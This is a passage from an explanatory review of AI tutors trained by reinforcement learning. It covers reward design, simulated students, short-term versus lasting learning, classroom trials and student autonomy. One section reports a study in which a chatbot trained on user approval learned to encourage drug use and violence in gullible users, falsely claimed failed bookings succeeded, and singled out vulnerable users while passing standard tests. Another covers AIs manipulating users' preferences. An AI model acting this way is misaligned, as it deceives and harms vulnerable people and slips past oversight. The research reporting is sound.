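Nam and colleagues' policy chooses whether the tutor should instruct, encourage, refocus the student or ask a question, and a language model then writes the message. The policy bases its choice on 25 numbers that summarise the conversation, such as whether the student has just asked a question. This makes the tutor's intentions easy to inspect, and training takes little compute. In simulation, more students solved the problem than with a tutor guided only by written instructions. But the 3,000 training conversations all concerned one problem about average speed, and the reward doesn't distinguish a student who worked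 out the answer from one who was told it.

Scarlatos and colleagues developed the method mentioned earlier that trains a tutor on comparisons between replies. Half of each reply's score came from the knowledge-tracing model's prediction, and half came from GPT-4o's rating of the reply for accuracy, useful hints, holding back the answer and similar qualities.

The tutor learned to ask easier questions. In one dialogue, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half-dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract her costs. GPT-4o worked out the profit on a half-dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" Both replies got 10 out of 10 for good practice, but the predicted chance of a correct answer was 59% for GPT-4o's question and 84% for the easier one. Under the scoring rule, the two replies would get

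GPT-4o: 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80

trained tutor: 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.92

A difference of more than 0.1 is enough to make a training pair, so the method would teach the tutor to prefer the easier question. That may be right for this student, who needs the cost of a half-dozen. But half of the reward always favours an easier question, even for a student who is ready for a harder one, and only the ratings for good practice counteract this.

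Across the test dialogues, the predicted chance of a correct answer averaged 65% for the trained tutor, 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors. Two university students also compared 50 sets of tutor replies and, on average, ranked the trained tutor's as most likely to get a correct answer, but their rankings barely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement), so their judgment isn't strong support.

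In PEARL, the reward is a set of grades from a judge. When Chang and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning, the average grade rose from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100, but the average conversation grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds. Longer conversations probably gave the tutor more chances to display the graded qualities. Later changes to the method raised the average grade to 92.1, but conversations still took 15 rounds. A penalty for extra turns then cut conversations to 6.9 rounds. The average grade rose slightly, to 92.9, though the grade for guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6.

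Experienced teachers compared PEARL's dialogues with other tutors' without knowing which was which. They preferred PEARL to the model it started from about two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half, but preferred both GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash to PEARL. The ratings from PEARL's grading model matched teachers' preferences on 82% of all dialogue pairs and 69% of those close in quality. The lower figure probably matters more for training, because the grader then compares several attempts by the same tutor at the same problem.

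### A language model in place of a child

All five tutors learned from simulated students, whose reactions limit how good a tutor trained this way can be. Adak and colleagues warn that if the simulated student is easy to exploit, training will reward the tutor for the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

The student in TutorRL and EDUARDO is a model that never changes, so only the text it is given can improve its score, and nothing carries over to the next conversation. It also has no days between lessons in which to forget what it was taught. In EDUARDO's training data, it could already solve the test variants 28% of the time without help. Teaching it may therefore largely mean making it more reliable at something it can sometimes do already, whereas a child may never have seen the method before.

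There is a good argument for using a weak model as the simulated student instead of telling a strong one to act confused. The weak model's mistakes are real, so the tutor has to find out what went wrong. Models told to play students make staged mistakes and then learn unnaturally well. But Macina and colleagues accept that even a language model's real mistakes differ from a developing child's, and that the model has neither a child's limited working memory nor a child's feelings.

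The simulated student is also unusually cooperative. It is told that it will take a test at the end and should collaborate with the teacher. The Tennessee pupils who used Khanmigo, by contrast, seldom sent it any mathematical reasoning. EDUARDO learned to draw reasoning out of a student willing to write it down, and had no practice with pupils who repeatedly answer "idk" and then leave.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) points out that it is hard to make language models follow even basic patterns of human learning, such as improving quickly at first and then more slowly. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulation is valid only if its designers specify what the student knows and how that knowledge changes. Otherwise, a fluent model tends to sound like a student but lack a student's limitations.

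PEARL's simulated student goes some way towards this. During the conversation, it tracks which pieces of knowledge the student has mastered, and it has settings for five traits, including perseverance and attention. Human experts who saw a reply to a real tutoring conversation correctly judged 62% of the time whether a student or the simulator had written it, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But a tutor's training depends on how the simulated student reacts to teaching, and as Adak and colleagues note, a simulator can sound realistic and still react unrealistically.

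Testing a tutor with several simulated students helps a little. PEARL improved on its starting model by 11 to 15 points with each of three simulators, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of one simulator. But all three are language models and may share the same faults, as the fractions tutor's student models did.

### A chess tutor trained on real players' mistakes

A simulator can also learn from real students' records. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate simulators of 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. They measured fidelity (how well a simulator matched the person's own responses) and responsiveness (how often it reached the right answer after reading a tutor's advice). In chess, the simulators chose the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 given the player's history. After advice, they found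 the right move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4.

The fidelity result is useful evidence that real records improve on role-play. Responsiveness is a stranger measure because it compares the simulator with the correct answer instead of with what the person did after getting advice. If a real player follows good advice 60% of the time, a simulator that did the same would score 0.60 and rank below one that scored 0.91. The chess and mathematics records contained no tutoring, so a language model wrote the advice for them.

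Yang and colleagues then trained a chess tutor with reinforcement learning. The tutor comments on a real player's bad move, a simulated player reads the comment and chooses again, and a chess engine measures how much better the new move is. The simulated player models players in general, not one individual.

Like TutorRL's retest, this reward is measured while the student retries the same problem with the tutor's words in view, so the tutor can raise it by naming the move. In one set of training runs, the student simulators found the right move 96% of the time when the advice diagnosed the mistake and supplied the correction, but 61% of the time when it only asked questions. Yang and colleagues countered this by multiplying the reward by a score for teaching through questions. A tutor that shows no sign of this style keeps only about 14% of its reward. A second multiplier lowers the reward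 when the tutor describes the board wrongly.

Eight competitive chess players then rated the advice of three tutors without knowing which tutor had given it. They produced 74 sets of ratings covering 30 positions.

| | No reinforcement learning | Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | Trained with StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with no seriously misleading error | 75.7% | 71.6% | 90.5% |
| Quality of guidance (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 3.08 | 3.31 |
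| Fit to a student who prefers questions (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 2.42 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim did best on every measure, including among the three strongest players, but the better simulator may not be the main reason. Only this tutor's reward included the multipliers for asking questions and describing the board correctly, and its biggest advantages were in accuracy and in suiting a student who prefers questions. It led the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 by only 0.23 points on overall quality of guidance.

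Yang and colleagues reply that the multipliers also come from the simulator, since they use its internal signals, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. This is a practical advantage, but a separate program could have checked the style and accuracy of the other tutor's advice. Giving both tutors the same checks would have shown how much the simulated student itself mattered.

### No gains yet in human learning

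None of these six tutors has been shown to improve human learning. The chess players and teachers judged the quality of the advice and dialogues, but nobody measured whether a learner improved. Dinucu-Jianu et al. and Scarlatos et al. both say their methods still need testing with real students.

The evidence for language-model tutors in general is better. *StudentBench* (2026) measured the progress of 2,383 people on questions from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study. Those with AI tutors gained as much as those with expert human tutors, within the margin the researchers had set for equivalence. In the mathematics sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, more correct practice and larger gains. If speed is part of the cause, EDUARDO's shorter reasoning could be an advantage. But the study compared AI tutoring with human tutoring and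 no tutoring, so it doesn't show whether training with simulated students makes a language model a better tutor.

The Taipei trial doesn't show this either, because its learned policy chose only the problems and not what the chatbot said.

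## What short training episodes leave out

A tutoring policy can raise scores on a valid end-of-lesson test and still teach little that lasts. Most of the conversational tutors above learned from episodes that covered a single problem, so their training did not measure the benefits that many good teaching decisions bring weeks or months later.

### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, what a student can do during or just after practice, from learning, a lasting change that lets the student still do it months later and in new situations. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which one improved without the other.

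Extra practice can improve later recall even when it can't raise a student's current score. In 1929 the psychologist Krueger had two groups study word lists until they could recall every word. One group stopped there, while the other continued until it had done twice as many study trials. The second group remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. A reward based on the same day's score gives a tutor no credit for this extra practice, and a reward for speed penalises it.

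Spacing has a similar effect. High-school students who learned French words in one 30-minute block did about as well on an immediate test as students who spread the same half hour over three days. Four days later, the students who had spread it out did 35% better.

The useful gaps can be very long. In *Maintenance of Foreign Language Vocabulary and the Spacing Effect*, Bahrick and colleagues (1993) followed four people who learned and relearned 300 foreign words. Leaving 56 days between sessions made learning slightly slower than leaving 14, but the learners remembered far more when tested one to five years after the sessions ended. Thirteen sessions 56 days apart worked about as well as 26 sessions 14 days apart, but they stretched the course from about one year to nearly two, far longer than any training episode described so far.

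Four people are too few to settle how long the gaps between study sessions should be, and most research on spacing covers much shorter periods. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) found that only about a dozen earlier studies had tested memory after a day or more, and only a handful after more than a week. There is strong evidence that spacing helps, but much less evidence on how a tutor should schedule a school year.

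Robert Bjork calls obstacles like these "desirable difficulties", because they slow students down or cause more mistakes during practice but help them retain more. He explains this by separating how easily something comes to mind now (retrieval strength) from how well a person has learned it (storage strength). Repeating a word ten times in a row makes it easy to recall for the next few minutes, so a test at the end of the lesson mostly measures retrieval strength.

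Making work harder is often bad teaching. A beginner who can't start a problem gains little from being left alone with it for an hour, and a student with an exam tomorrow may be right to cram. A designer can't fix a short-sighted reward by adding a bonus for difficulty, because the tutor needs some evidence of which difficulties help later.

### Benefits that arrive after the last reward

If a training episode ends with a test at four o'clock, a benefit that appears in June has a weight of exactly zero.

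Training on short episodes does no harm when the same action is best for both today's test and the one in June. A clear explanation of a student's mistake, for example, may well raise both scores. It does harm when different actions are best for each test, as with spacing. EDUARDO stopped setting independent work for this reason.

Making the episode longer is only a partial fix. Hallmark's program discounted rewards by 10% per step, and at that rate a point earned 100 steps later is worth less than 0.00003 points now. A designer can remove the discount, but the delayed score will still be noisy. Suppose one choice of activity changes an exam score months later by 0.01 SD. Detecting this 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 157,000 students for each option. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD on a quiz the same afternoon would take about 1,600, so designers who reward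 the quiz give their program a signal it can learn from.

An invented example shows how much the choice of test can matter. A tutor can either tell a student how to solve a problem or leave the student to work on it independently. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the average gains are:

| | Gain on today's test | Gain on a delayed test |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Independent work | 0.10 | 0.20 |

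If the reward counts only today's test, the policy learns to tell. Suppose the designer adds the delayed test with a weight of w:

telling: 0.30 + 0.05w

independent work: 0.10 + 0.20w

The two are equal when 0.15w = 0.20, so independent work scores higher only if w is greater than 1.33. Even with equal weight on the two tests, the tutor would choose telling, which scores 0.35 against 0.30 for independent work. With a weight of 2, independent work scores higher, 0.50 to 0.40.

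The necessary weight also depends on how many students take the delayed test. If 40% miss it and the software records their gain as zero, the average delayed gains fall to 0.03 and 0.12, and the weight has to exceed 2.22 before the tutor changes its choice. A school that cares only about what students retain could drop today's test from the reward, but then no reward would be available until the delayed test.

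### Rewarding permanent words in 1972

In the German vocabulary experiment Atkinson reported in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (1972), the policy aimed to maximize the number of words the student knew permanently. This number could be estimated during the lesson, so the experiment could reward lasting learning without waiting a week for the test.

Suppose one word is certainly unknown and another is certainly in the temporary state. To use invented values for Atkinson's probabilities, let studying the unknown word have a 50% chance of teaching it, with 30% of successes becoming permanent at once. Studying the temporary word has a 40% chance of making it permanent. Ignoring any forgetting before the lesson ends, the two possible rewards give:

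| Word studied | Added correct answers at the end of the lesson | Added permanent words |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Temporary | 0 | 0.40 |

A policy rewarded for correct answers at the end of the lesson would move on to the unknown word, because the student can already answer the half-learned one. Atkinson's rule would return to the half-learned word to consolidate it. With real students, that rule easily beat random order on a test a week later.

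The delayed test was also a check on Atkinson's model. If students had remembered the words it classed as temporarily learned, or forgotten the ones it classed as permanently learned, the policy could easily have lost to the random order. His solution is hard to copy outside vocabulary learning, because nobody has as good a model of how a conversation about fractions in October affects algebra the following spring.

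### Practice scores and unaided exams

The largest gap between performance and learning in recent research on chatbots comes from a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly a thousand students in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

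The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. One group had only the textbook and course notes. Another also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but was given the solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Both chatbots followed written instructions, and no one trained either on a reward for student learning.

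| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 (48% higher) | 0.27 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 (127% higher) | 0.32 (no significant difference) |

A policy rewarded for practice scores would rank GPT Tutor first, GPT Base second and the textbook last. On the exam, students who had practiced with GPT Base did worst of the three groups, and using it lowered their scores by about 0.2 SD. The very large advantage that GPT Tutor students had in practice had disappeared.

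GPT Base also often gave wrong answers. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers repeatedly sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", and got a correct reply 51% of the time. Its mistakes might have caused the damage, but where GPT Base tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, its users did not do significantly worse on the matching exam question. The evidence on its arithmetic errors was less clear. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch".

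It is harder to tell which safeguard protected GPT Tutor's students, because the chatbot was both given the solutions and instructed to withhold them. Testing a version with the solutions but without that instruction would have separated the effects of these two safeguards.

Students didn't notice the problem. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, although they hadn't. Student ratings would therefore have been as misleading a reward as practice scores.

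The exam came at the end of the same session. The harm from GPT Base appeared as soon as students lost access to it, so a reward based on an unaided test the same day would have detected the harm. But the exam can't show whether GPT Tutor's students remembered more or less than the textbook group a month later.

### Longer trials of access to a tutor

The University of Maryland trial mentioned earlier ran for a whole term. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them got a GPT-4o assistant that could draw on the course materials.

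In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower. Their recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, the estimated loss in grades was smaller, at 0.27 SD. In another draft of the paper, the estimate is 0.29 SD and significant only at the 10% level. Homework scores didn't rise either, unlike in Turkey, where the chatbots improved the work students did with them.

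These are very large effects for a tool that few students used. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of the students with access opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had only one session. If the whole loss of 0.37 SD had come through that 15%, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. This assumes that use was equally low in the sections behind the 0.37 figure. The same calculation for participation gives 6 SD, which is far too large to be plausible.

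So either the assistant affected people who never used it, or something else explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues point to wider use of AI at the university. An official assistant might, for instance, have made students more comfortable using other chatbots. Chance differences between instructors seem at least as plausible, since there were only 30 instructors and they normally influence both grades and the amount of online work in their courses.

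Bartanen also objects to the word "tutoring". The assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. About 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% sought feedback on the student's own work. The trial gives a university good reason to be cautious about adding such an assistant, but it provides little evidence about what a well-designed tutor would do.

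An eight-week trial in Sierra Leone, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), had the opposite result. It covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. Half the classrooms used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that responds mostly with questions, in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. Each pair of pupils shared a device. Their teachers planned the lessons, introduced each topic and led a discussion afterwards.

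The pupils with Gemini gained 0.258 SD more than the others, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Low use was not a problem in this trial, since 69% of them did at least the 12 hours requested. But stronger pupils benefited more, and the trial's estimated gain for a pupil who started 1 SD below average was only about 0.06 SD.

An outside company wrote and ran the tests, which is reassuring because Google helped to run the trial. However, the tests came too early to show whether the learning lasted. Lessons ended on 5 December 2025, and data collection finished on 10 December, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials. Google and Fab AI equate the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, but nobody knows how much of it lasted until Easter. They say that longer research is needed, and they defend short trials by saying that schools have to make decisions now. Gemini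 changed versions during the trial, so by the end of a five-year study, the tutor being evaluated would probably no longer exist.

A delayed test can take place only a week after practice. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 American middle schoolers, some of whom were randomly given AI help with their mathematics practice. All were tested a week later. Pupils with the AI progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right. The delayed test showed a marginally significant gain when pupils had to master each step before moving on, mostly on material they had practised. A reward based on the number of questions completed would have been lower with the AI tutor than without it.

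All these trials test access to a tutor in a particular setting. Nobody trained two tutors on different rewards and compared what their students remembered, so the trials can't show that a delayed reward produces better teaching. Even the Taipei trial, which did test a learned policy over five months, finished with an end-of-course exam.

### Professors who raised the wrong grades

Human teachers also respond to early measures of their work, and there are much better records of what happens to their students later. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses data on 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy randomly assigns students to professors. Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and takes the same exam, which the professors mark jointly. Students must then take more advanced courses that build on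 the material.

Professors had small but real effects on students' grades in both calculus and later courses. Having a professor 1 SD better at raising calculus grades raised a student's calculus grade by about 0.05 SD, and professors differed about as much in their effect on later grades. But the professors who were good at raising calculus grades were generally not the ones who were good at raising later grades.

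Students of less experienced instructors without doctorates got better grades in calculus but did worse in the later courses. Students also gave higher ratings to professors who raised their current grades and lower ratings to those who improved their later results. The calculus professor who ranked last for later results ranked seventh best for current grades and sixth best in student evaluations.

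Carrell and West summarise this by saying that professors who excel at raising current grades harm later achievement, but their direct test supports that claim only weakly. The correlation between professors' effects on current grades and on later achievement was about −0.15 and not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that current grades at the academy were almost no guide to which professors prepared students for later courses. That is still a problem for a university that uses such measures to decide promotions.

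One likely reason is that professors saw the exam in advance and could choose how much time to spend preparing students for it. A tutoring policy will learn which lessons raise the score over thousands of training episodes, even without access to the exam. Carrell and West mention a proposal to write new questions for each test, which would make coaching on old questions useless. EDUARDO's test on a new problem is similar, but new questions can't show what students will forget.

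Carrell and West also cite two estimates of how quickly schoolteachers' effects on test scores fade. In one, 20% of the effect remained after a year. In the other, for mathematics, about half remained after one year and none after two. If the gain in Sierra Leone faded at similar rates, between 0.05 and 0.13 SD would remain a year later. This is only a rough guide, because a chatbot in Sierra Leone may have quite different effects from an American teacher.

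### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later one they care about. Doctors use blood pressure this way, because waiting for heart attacks takes years. In tutoring, nearly every test-based reward is a surrogate for what students will know later.

Carrell and West's model of a professor's influence is a convenient way to see what a surrogate needs:

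effect on later courses = r × (effect on the current grade) + f

Here r is the share of the current effect that lasts, and f is the professor's effect on later courses that doesn't show up in the current grade, such as the effect of giving students a deeper understanding. The current grade is a good surrogate if r is well above zero and f hardly varies between professors. At the academy, r was about −0.14. On these estimates, professors' effects on current grades accounted for only about 2% of the variation in their later effects, and f accounted for the rest.

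A correlation between early and late scores isn't enough to rule this out. Students who do well in calculus usually do well in engineering too, at least partly because some students are better at mathematics. A tutor's designer needs to know whether *raising* the early score raises the late one. The early score can fully replace the late one only if the tutor's choices affect the late score entirely through the early one, and an extra point on the early test raises the late score by the same amount whichever policy produced it.

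Some early tests predict next term's results better than others. An unaided test is better than a score earned with the tutor's help, as the Turkish students' results showed. A test after a week should predict better than a test after a minute, because temporary knowledge has had some time to fade. It also helps if the questions require the understanding that later courses use.

Even a reliable surrogate can become unreliable once a policy is trained on it. In the earlier choice between telling and independent work, for example, all the old records might come from tutors who set independent work. In those records, a gain of 0.10 today goes with a gain of 0.20 later, so the designer predicts the delayed gain by doubling today's, a rule that fits the records perfectly. A policy trained on this rule then tries telling, which raises today's score by 0.30. The rule predicts a delayed gain of 0.60,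 but the true gain is 0.05.

The policy has exploited an over-optimistic prediction, as the neural network did in the Taipei simulations. The designer needs delayed results from students taught by the new policy. More records from the old tutors wouldn't help, since none of them taught that way.

Those results can come from a sample of students. The program could keep learning from the early test while the school gave a delayed test to a random tenth of the class groups each month. If the rule predicted a gain of 0.60 and the true gain was 0.05, the error would be obvious after the first round with enough students in the sample, and the designer could correct the rule before training continued.

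## What the policy does to a student's independence

A delayed test measures what students remember, but not whether they can manage their own studies after the tutoring ends. Researchers usually call this ability autonomy, a word with at least three meanings.

Autonomy can mean control over what and how students study, self-reliance (the ability to work without help), or having aims of one's own that the tutor hasn't shaped to suit its reward. A student who can get any answer by pressing a button has plenty of control but may be losing self-reliance. If the tutor picks every problem, a student may become a self-reliant programmer without ever choosing what to work on. Someone who chooses freely and works alone may still pick easy exercises because a year with an app has made them prefer those.

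### Rewards that rise when the student changes

A tutoring policy's reward depends on what the student does, so the policy can increase its reward by choosing better actions for the student as they are, or by changing the student into one who produces more reward. For example, it can gain a lot by getting the student into the habit of returning if the reward counts visits, or by encouraging a preference for easy problems if the reward counts completed ones.

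Suppose a policy gets one point for each problem finished. A student who enjoys hard problems finishes four per session. If the policy switches to easy problems, the student is bored at first and finishes only two, but then gets used to them and finishes six in every later session. Over H sessions the totals are

hard problems: 4H

easy problems: 2 + 6(H − 1) = 6H − 4

The totals are equal after two sessions, and easy problems lead from the third onwards. A policy with a one-session horizon would keep setting hard problems. A longer horizon can favour easy ones, which is awkward because it is also the natural way to give a tutor credit for learning that lasts.

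*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops the general theory by adding the person's "cognitive state" to the usual decision process. This state includes anything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs or emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

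In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. The total is zero after two theories and 100 after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Shortening the horizon isn't a reliable cure. Clickbait earns a click now and costs the user's trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further may not. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each:

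| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Often makes it pay to change the person |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person's as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop further |
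| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Still allows clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of the person, which designers consider correct | Someone has to pick the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | May allow only inaction |

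The cautious objectives suit teaching badly, because a tutor that had no effect on a pupil's interest in mathematics would be disappointing. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and cite Bassen's linear algebra scheduler as a system whose main value may be its influence on people. Schools mostly use something like the privileged reward, since adults decide that the judgement of the pupil's future, educated self should count.

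The theory also fits some tutoring rewards better than others. Minutes of use and student ratings rise directly when a student's tastes change, but a score on an unaided test set by someone else doesn't rise just because the student has come to like easy work. A policy might still raise that score by making the student keener to practise, but few people would object.

### Training on users' approval

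Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot is rewarded for user approval. Other language models played the users of a small, already safety-trained chatbot and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the chatbot to make the replies users liked more likely and the others less likely. They used a method called KTO as a stand-in for the stronger reinforcement learning methods they expect developers to use later.

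The chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It also told users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. The researchers then set up the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users were gullible or dependent and the rest approved of sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in those users.

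The safeguards worked poorly. In the therapy conversations, adding safety examples to the training data did little good, even when they made up 75% of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from training stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted the 2%.

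A tutor that learned from students' ratings could go wrong in the same way, by giving answers to the few who reward it for them and teaching everyone else properly. Its average results would look fine. But Williams and colleagues tested no tutors or real users, and they decided in advance which simulated users would approve of harmful replies. Their conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and the chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses its users already had rather than slowly changing what they wanted. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

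Nobody has shown that a deployed tutoring policy raises its reward by changing students' aims. The trials in the earlier sections measured scores and use, so they would probably have missed such a change. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), an experiment in physics teaching, found signs that AI feedback reduced students' autonomy, but the effect was largely limited to their behaviour and did not reach their deeper beliefs. This is slightly reassuring, though the experiment was too short and light to rule out deeper effects from years of use.

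### A button that reveals the best move

There is much better evidence about self-reliance. *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025) reports a 12-week trial in chess clubs, which Stefanos Poulidis ran with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who had also studied the Turkish students. According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), the trial had 216 participants, about half of them aged 18 or under, and all had trained for at least a year.

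In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all participants played training games against a chess engine on the same platform. The platform told players when a position had an important best move, but not what it was. After they moved, it confirmed their choice or revealed what they had missed. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move before they played. The platform selected positions by looking for an optimal move, so the study didn't test a policy that had learned from students' progress.

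Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30%, while those without it improved by 64%. The button group did better in training games at first, but the other group had caught up by the twelfth week. Over that time, the button group went from pressing it about five times per game to 11. Using the button hurt learning when the position was difficult but within the player's ability, and made little difference when the position was trivial or hopeless.

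The players knew that using the button had a drawback. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* quotes one as saying, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial lost less from having the button, but they still lost something, and stronger players lost no less than beginners. The difference between players with and without the button was still there in tests weeks after the training ended.

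The button group also played 24% fewer training games, and many said using it made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to games played, playing 24% fewer would cut a 64% gain to about 49%. Less practice could explain nearly half of the gap, and the loss of effort within each game would have to explain most of the rest.

It's less clear that control itself did the harm. The button let players decide when to get help, but it also gave them a stronger kind of help that the other group never had. A third group, shown moves at times the platform chose, would have separated these effects. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members who hadn't joined the study. However, people who sign up for extra training are probably keener than those who don't.

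The result fits the Turkish trial, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports something similar for general-purpose assistants. People did better with the AI, but once they lost it, their performance dropped sharply and they were less persistent.

### A policy that decides when to allow AI

If students press the help button too often, a policy could control when they can use it. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) used reinforcement learning to train such a policy. It decided only when a student could start using an ordinary chatbot, and did no teaching itself. Once granted, access lasted until the next task.

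The policy considered the time spent on the task, the number of wrong answers and whether the student had used AI on earlier tasks. Its reward had five parts:

- A large bonus when the student completed the task.
- A small penalty for each step of time.
- A bonus for contrast, which the policy earned by allowing AI if the student hadn't yet used it on any task, or withholding it if the student had used it on every earlier task.
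- A penalty for allowing AI before the student had made a mistake, and a bonus for allowing it afterwards. The bonus grew with time on the task.
- A further penalty for allowing AI early in the task, which shrank to zero as a set time approached.

The bonus for help after mistakes comes from research on "productive failure", the idea that struggling with a problem first can prepare students to learn from an explanation. Rotter and colleagues trained the policy on simulated students, using knowledge tracing and estimates from a pilot with nine people. They then tried it on 105 university students, who read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered multiple-choice questions on each. After a drawing game to distract them from the texts, the students answered similar questions without AI.

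| | AI always allowed | Learned policy | AI never allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 36 | 37 | 32 |
| Unaided score (out of 8) | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |
| Own answers judged correctly (out of 8) | 5.17 | 5.95 | 5.84 |
| Requests to the chatbot | 11.25 | 2.46 | 0 |

Students under the learned policy did significantly better than those who always had AI (p = 0.014), and were better at judging which of their answers were right. They did no better than students who never had AI. Rotter and colleagues suggest that timed access may still be better than a ban because students under the learned policy made fewer mistakes during the tasks, but this difference was no longer significant after adjustment for gender. The learned policy was fairly close to a ban in practice, since 43% of its students never used the chatbot.

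Even the main result calls for caution. All the students in a session had the same condition, and there were only nine sessions, so one or two unusual sessions could have affected the averages. The experimenter also strongly encouraged students to use AI whenever they had it, which may have made unlimited access look worse than it normally would be.

As in Taipei, the designers had written most of their teaching theory into the reward. They didn't use the unaided test in training, and nobody compared the policy with a simple rule that might have done just as well, such as unlocking the chatbot after two wrong answers.

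One student noticed that mistakes unlocked the chatbot and was "tempted to answer wrong purposely". The policy would have received its bonus for a deliberate mistake too, because the reward was the same whether a student was struggling or pretending to. Rotter and colleagues expect this problem to grow as students get used to such a system.

### Should the tutor decide?

The chess and vocabulary results favour a tutor that makes the decisions. Good intentions don't seem to be enough to make students use a tutor well. Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Regulating the AI Tutor*, asked 98 German students aged 14 and 15 what they wanted from a chatbot before a mathematics exercise. About 70% wanted to check their understanding, but on average only 16% of their requests did so, and at least half the students never asked for a check. Of the goals students stated, only wanting final answers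 predicted what they did. Among students who chose that goal, 46% of requests were for completed solutions, compared with 19% among the others.

These students scored 67.5% before using the chatbot and 56.9% afterwards. The drop doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, because the study had no comparison group and the second test covered mathematical modelling instead of the linear and quadratic questions in the first. A language model classified the messages, and human experts had not finished checking its classifications. The chatbot was not trained for teaching with reinforcement learning.

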